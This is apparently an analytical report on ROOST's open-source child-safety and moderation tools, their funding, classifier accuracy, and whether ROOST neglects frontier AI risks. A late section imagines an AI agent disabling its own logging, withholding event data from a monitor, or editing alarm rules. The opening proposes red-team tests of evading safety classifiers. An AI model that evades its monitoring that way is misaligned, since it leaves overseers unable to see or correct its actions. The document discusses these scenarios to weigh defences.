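Researchers could test much of this directly by giving one team a classifier's weights and another team only an ordinary user's access, allowing both the same amount of time, and comparing how often each gets forbidden content past the classifier. If the team with the weights did only slightly better, Trager would look right about determined evaders. If it did far better, and its methods also worked on other companies' classifiers, Krueger's worry would be much better supported. Repeating the test after the developers had retrained the model would show whether Mavroudis's long-term improvement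 was happening. Researchers would also need to measure how long the improved version took to reach small platforms.

They would have to measure the benefits as well. ROOST says that thousands of registered providers send child-safety hotlines too few reports or none, so even an imperfect detector might find a lot of abuse on services that previously had no detector. The number of reports would be a poor measure by itself because, as ROOST points out, it can rise when more platforms are looking, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

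OpenAI's F1 scores don't show whether publishing safety tools helps people evade them, because the scores come from fixed sets of examples and evaders change what they post. Child-safety tools can be tested independently, however. *Towards a framework for evaluating CSAM prevention and detection* describes how REPHRAIN, a British research centre, assessed five government-funded prototypes for protecting children in encrypted messaging. It calls this the first independent, public evaluation of the industry's automated child-protection tools.

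Portnoff's study of CSAM detection tools for ROOST might supply some of the missing evidence. Six days after ROOST announced the study, OpenAI called for shared, independent testing of such tools in a model card, and ROOST said it looked forward to working with OpenAI on it. In its summary of the study, ROOST promises an assessment of performance gaps and a practical guide to evaluating detection tools, but does not mention deliberate evasion, so it is unclear whether Portnoff will measure it. A detector could do well on ordinary images and still be easy to fool, so accuracy figures alone would not show whether secrecy protects children. If the study covers evasion, ROOST will have to decide how much of the result to publish. It could report how often each tool failed without explaining how the testers got past it.

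## Whether ROOST's resources and scope are adequate

The CSAM study adds to the work of an organisation that already maintains two large programs and a growing collection of models. Whether ROOST can do all this depends on its money, its staff and the skills of the platforms it wants to help. A separate question is whether it should also address frontier AI risks, which it could leave untouched even if it does its chosen work well. These are large-scale harms from the most capable AI systems, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

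### Money and engineers

ROOST said in its launch press release that the $27 million was for "its first four years of operations", which is about $6.75 million a year until early 2029. The amount in cash may be less, because after its first 100 days ROOST described an initial $28.5 million as "funding and in-kind contributions". In-kind contributions could be engineers' time or computing credits.

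Even so, ROOST should be able to afford a development team. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, ten would cost $2.5 million, a little over a third of the yearly budget. But in May 2026, fifteen months after the launch, ROOST wrote in its roadmap that it had not yet hired full-time engineers and was looking for applicants. It had promised "dedicated technical teams providing hands-on support" in the press release. ROOST's staff page in November 2026 included a president, a chief operating officer, a head of product, a product manager, a community manager, a marketing manager and a leader of special projects. ROOST's project rules mention contracted engineers, so it may have paid for programming without hiring engineers as staff.

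Considering this, ROOST has produced a fair amount. It released Coop 1.0 in June 2026 and Osprey 1.1.0 later that year. It also runs the office hours for Meta's hash-matching program. For Coop, it plans checks on the quality of reviewers' decisions, better search, and reports to child-abuse hotlines outside the United States. ROOST warns that its dates depend on assumptions about team size, and that some of the AI features tentatively planned for 2027 need sustained funding and more people.

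ROOST limits its scope by excluding age verification, which it thinks other teams already cover, and tools for a platform's ordinary users. A small forum that adopts Coop therefore has to build its own "report this post" button before its users' complaints can reach the review queue.

### Upkeep, expertise and the missing platforms

*ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* (Khan, 2025), published a month after the launch, described several of the practical difficulties. Khan worked at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and broadly supported ROOST. The publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed that it had received grants from the Knight Foundation, one of ROOST's funders. ROOST now lists the article on its blog as a partner post.

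Khan's first concern was upkeep. The example was log4j, a free logging component maintained by a small group. Companies everywhere had built it into their products by the time a serious flaw became known in 2021. Coop could have the same problem on a smaller scale. It holds evidence of child abuse and can trigger bans, so a security hole in it would be worse than one in most moderation software. Outside contributors help, but volunteers can leave and can't be required to fix an urgent bug at a weekend. Until ROOST has engineers whose job is to fix such bugs, upkeep is probably the best-founded worry about its resources.

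Khan also thought small developers and nonprofits might lack the expertise to adapt the tools. ROOST has largely agreed. At FOSDEM, ROOST staff said Osprey could be "a little overwhelming" for a new team with few events to process, and that it often feels like overkill until a platform suffers a big attack. ROOST also acknowledges in its roadmap that Coop was complex to deploy and that its commercial origins made it harder for others to run. Version 1.0 was supposed to simplify Coop, but Kyodo, the small messaging platform that published its costs through ROOST, runs it with four different data stores, which is a lot for a small team to maintain.

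Khan suggested training, grants or dedicated technical support. ROOST offers office hours, working groups and a chat server. Kyodo's chief executive told ROOST that the fix for one problem arrived within two days. ROOST also arranged a working session between Kyodo and NCMEC to improve Kyodo's reports. That help is generous, but a staff of this size seems unlikely to be able to arrange such sessions for hundreds of platforms.

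Khan noted that Meta, Reddit and Snap had not joined, and that without them ROOST might struggle to set standards for the whole industry. None of the three was listed as a partner on ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* page in June 2026. Meta is a partial exception because Coop uses its hash-matching program, for which ROOST has thanked the company. Snap and Reddit have less need of ROOST because they had already built their own tools, as Discord's Clint Smith told Platformer.

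Their absence makes little difference to Kyodo, which can run Coop whether or not Snap does. It matters more for plans such as ROOST's "safety decision taxonomy", a proposed common vocabulary for complicated patterns of abuse, such as linked accounts acting together. Platforms could use it to describe the same attack in the same terms, but it would be much less useful if several of the largest platforms used something else.

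### What the tools have done in practice

The most detailed evidence about Osprey comes from Bluesky, a ROOST partner, in a case study that ROOST published. Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* reports that Osprey handles over 45 million events a day at Bluesky, and that Bluesky's rules produce more than 100,000 enforcement actions daily. Previously, analysts who spotted a new kind of spam had to ask an engineer to write the rule into Bluesky's code. With Osprey, they write it themselves, and the team now writes 22 rules a month, up from 13. Bluesky also expects to save about $70,000 a year on data storage.

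This is good evidence that Osprey can handle a large network and suits the people who use it. It is harder to tell whether Bluesky's users are safer, because Chang gives no figures for wrongful actions or missed abuse. If 1% of those enforcement actions were mistakes, Bluesky would wrongly act against 1,000 posts or accounts every day.

Kyodo's results are smaller but closer to what ROOST was set up to achieve. Its six reviewers handled about 5,600 cases in one week, and the platform filed 19 reports with NCMEC in under two weeks. ROOST says that Coop caught 19 threats to child safety that would otherwise have gone undetected. The reports are a real result, but it is less certain that Kyodo would have missed these cases without Coop. Kyodo was already sending reports by hand before it had Coop, so it must have been finding some cases, and ROOST doesn't explain how it knows that these 19 would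 have been missed.

Kyodo's $260 a month comes to $3,120 a year, excluding the reviewers' time and the hours its engineers spent on installation. ROOST also quotes an unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users as saying that Coop cut its safety team's costs by about 95%. That figure probably refers to software, since it can hardly include the moderators' pay unless the organisation dismissed nearly all of them.

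Smith wrote for Discord that more than 360 million users were part of an ecosystem where open-source safety tools were in use. This is the largest adoption figure but the least informative, because Smith chaired ROOST's board and the number presumably includes Discord's users, whom Osprey was already helping to protect before ROOST existed.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance is further removed from ROOST than any of these users. Before it registered Coop on 9 November 2026, it reviewed the software against nine criteria, including documentation, privacy, independence from any one supplier's platform and a design that avoids harm. Its registry also includes Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap. Coop's listing should reassure a government or charity that the software is properly open and documented, but the criteria ROOST describes do not include how much abuse a tool catches.

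### Paying moderators instead

*Roost Must Prove Itself Good. That's a Reasonable Request*, a blog post by Aramzs, criticized ROOST's choice of project as much as its budget. Aramzs argued that moderation at huge scale has never worked properly and that standard tools for it might only entrench the biggest platforms. Aramzs suggested that the money might do more good if it supported small communities that don't need such tools, or paid for a nonprofit that employed human moderators, with good training, fair wages and bearable hours, and lent them to projects that qualified.

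If a moderator cost $60,000 a year to employ, ROOST's $6.75 million would pay for about 112 moderators for one year. That is enough for about 19 platforms the size of Kyodo, which has six reviewers. The moderators could make decisions for those platforms, which Coop can't do. But this help would end when the money ran out, while any number of platforms can keep using a program that ROOST has already released.

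The moderators would also need a review console. Without one, they would be working as Kyodo's moderators did before, with a growing backlog and no proper queues. A free queue, in turn, is of little use to a platform with no money for reviewers. So the two ideas fit together better than Aramzs suggests, and the nonprofit would be a sensible thing for one of ROOST's philanthropic funders to try.

Aramzs also predicted that "free" tools would send customers to the funders' paid computing services. Kyodo instead rents its servers from DigitalOcean, which is not a founding partner, but its set-up still depends partly on OpenAI, one of the funders. ROOST says that all of Kyodo's safety data stays within Kyodo's own systems, yet its diagram of the set-up shows Coop checking content with OpenAI's moderation service, which runs on OpenAI's computers.

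### How good the AI classifier is

Computing costs are a bigger obstacle with gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI admits that the model is expensive to run on all content and that a classifier trained on enough examples can be more accurate. Small platforms can't easily deal with either weakness, because they lack both the computing budget to run the model on everything and the examples to train their own classifier.

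OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a harder test than the F1 comparison with the company's internal model. The testers gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model judged the content correctly under every policy. The larger published model was correct 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6%, and OpenAI's internal system 52.2%. The scoring is strict, but a platform that checks each post against a whole rulebook at once should still expect frequent errors.

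Two other issues matter to small teams. OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can include invented material that doesn't reflect the policy it was given, so a moderator can't simply trust the explanation. OpenAI also did not test how well the model classifies content in different languages, but it did run a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages. The larger model, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. ROOST wants its tools to suit moderators outside North America, many of whom would need to know whether the model's moderation accuracy varies as much between languages.

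ROOST has responded by also offering smaller models and helping platforms choose between models. In October 2026 it added PolicyLM, a model from the startup Musubi. PolicyLM has 1.7 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, say it is fast enough for live chat. They also introduce a guide, written by ROOST and Musubi, to weighing a model's accuracy on a platform's own policy against its cost and speed. A team could let a small model handle the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to gpt-oss-safeguard. That would solve much of the computing problem, but someone on the team would still have to set up and test the system.

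### The objection about frontier risks

Specialists in frontier AI risks do not appear to have criticised ROOST by name. David Krueger's warning about gpt-oss-safeguard came closest, but it was about evading one model. The case that ROOST neglects frontier risks is therefore an inference from its roadmap, which has nothing on biological weapons or loss of control, and from the anger of some AI researchers at the summit where it launched.

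According to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the organisers relegated a major international scientific report on AI safety to a side event, and the summit's head, Anne Bouverot, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the declaration's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

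Someone who shares that view might say that ROOST gave governments and companies a safety achievement to celebrate while they dropped the harder subject. The word "safety" makes this easier because it covers both spam filters and the control of superhuman machines. One partner post on ROOST's blog is titled "ROOST: Open source AI safety for everyone". Mozilla praised ROOST partly because it marked a turn away from the concerns of the Bletchley Park summit, a turn that Russell and Amodei regretted.

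But this criticism is mostly about the summit. François and colleagues had started the work at Columbia a year earlier, for reasons unrelated to the Paris declaration. There is also no sign that ROOST's donors would otherwise have paid for research on frontier risks.

In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, welcomed the summit's change of subject, arguing that talk of human extinction had always distracted policymakers from the "real and urgent risks" of advanced AI. MacCarthy doesn't mention ROOST either, but the argument helps its defenders because children are being abused online now, investigators know what useful reports look like, and a better tool can make a difference within weeks.

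It helps them only partly, because MacCarthy's list of real risks includes amateurs using AI to develop chemical or biological weapons. On that view, ROOST could reasonably ignore speculation about extinction, but someone would still have to deal with biological weapons. MacCarthy points to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose remit covers those weapons as well as fraud and child sexual abuse. One organisation can therefore work on both kinds of risk, but a government institute with its own agreements with AI companies is much better placed to do so than ROOST.

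### Three cases

How much this gap matters depends on the harm. One example is a user uploading an illegal image to a forum, which is the problem ROOST chose to address. Once the forum has access to the hash lists and classifiers, Coop can take it from detection to the NCMEC report. ROOST says no other free tool provides both review and reporting. Coop can do nothing about the person who made the image, or about copies that never reach a platform. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* explains that when OpenAI released the classifier, it also announced help for police investigators and messages that steer potential offenders towards support.

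ROOST has no project for handling dangerous biology questions to chatbots, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. But one of its models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, is an open version of Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses internally for such questions. Small, fast classifiers first pick out conversations about biology. Safety Reasoner then compares the chatbot's answers with a detailed list of categories to decide how the system should respond. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power for this kind of safety reasoning.

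The developer of a small chatbot could try to copy the arrangement with gpt-oss-safeguard, but would have to find the first-stage classifiers and write the biology policy. Writing the policy takes expert knowledge of which questions are dangerous and which ones any student might ask. OpenAI gave the gpt-oss-safeguard models no extra training in biology, and concluded that its earlier study of the worst harm someone could do with the underlying models still applied. Mistakes are also more serious here than in spam filtering, where a filter that misses five messages in 100 is good, because a determined person who wants a weapon can keep rephrasing the question until one version gets through.

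The larger difficulty is that a filter works only if someone chooses to run it. A company that offers a public chatbot has reasons to install one, but someone who downloads a powerful open-weight model and runs it at home can leave it out. Nothing ROOST could publish would change that, so any remedy has to come from whoever trains and releases the model.

The third case is an AI agent that weakens its own monitoring. For example, a company might let an agent maintain its servers, and the agent might switch off the logging that records its actions. Osprey could help somewhat, because it can apply rules to any kind of event. An engineer could write a rule that raises an alarm whenever the agent's account changes a monitoring setting. But as ROOST explains in its roadmap, Osprey can check only the data that other systems send to it. An agent that controlled those systems could stop sending the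 data, and one with enough access could edit the rule.

Spammers don't usually have access to the server, so ROOST had little reason to design for this. The company would need to keep the monitoring on machines the agent can't access, limit the agent's permissions and have outsiders test it. AI companies have started to move in that direction. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure after incidents involving rogue AI, set out plans for external evaluators in November 2026.

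ROOST may have to think about unreliable agents anyway, because it plans to add "agentic review" to Coop in 2027. An AI agent would reason about a case while a person stays involved. If the agent misread a policy or hid a mistake, a moderator might approve the wrong decision thousands of times. ROOST has at least recruited for this kind of knowledge. It said Vinay Rao, whom it hired as technology chief in 2025, had worked at Anthropic on harms "from catastrophic to agentic".

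### The partnership with Mila

ROOST's clearest step towards addressing harms from AI systems themselves is its partnership with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. At a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris in May 2026, the two signed an agreement to work together on research, datasets, evaluation and tools. According to Mila (2026), the first aim is to detect conversations in which a chatbot may be harming a young person, for example by encouraging self-harm or suicide, and to direct the user to support.

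This goes beyond ROOST's original work, because the danger comes from the chatbot's replies rather than another user. Ordinary content filters are poorly suited to it because a conversation can become harmful over many messages, none of which would break a rule by itself. ROOST has since announced the first result, a lightweight, real-time suicide-prevention guardrail from Mila.

Bengio is one of the best-known scientists warning of catastrophic risks from AI, so Mila would be a natural partner if ROOST ever wanted to work on them. So far, ROOST and Mila have named violent extremism and child sexual exploitation as subjects for later work. ROOST has under $7 million a year and still has engineers to hire, so it has good reason to stay with problems like these, where a small platform can install a tool and use it the same week. Its funders have much larger budgets, and two of them, OpenAI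 and Google, build the most capable models. Their support for ROOST is no substitute for work on frontier risks.
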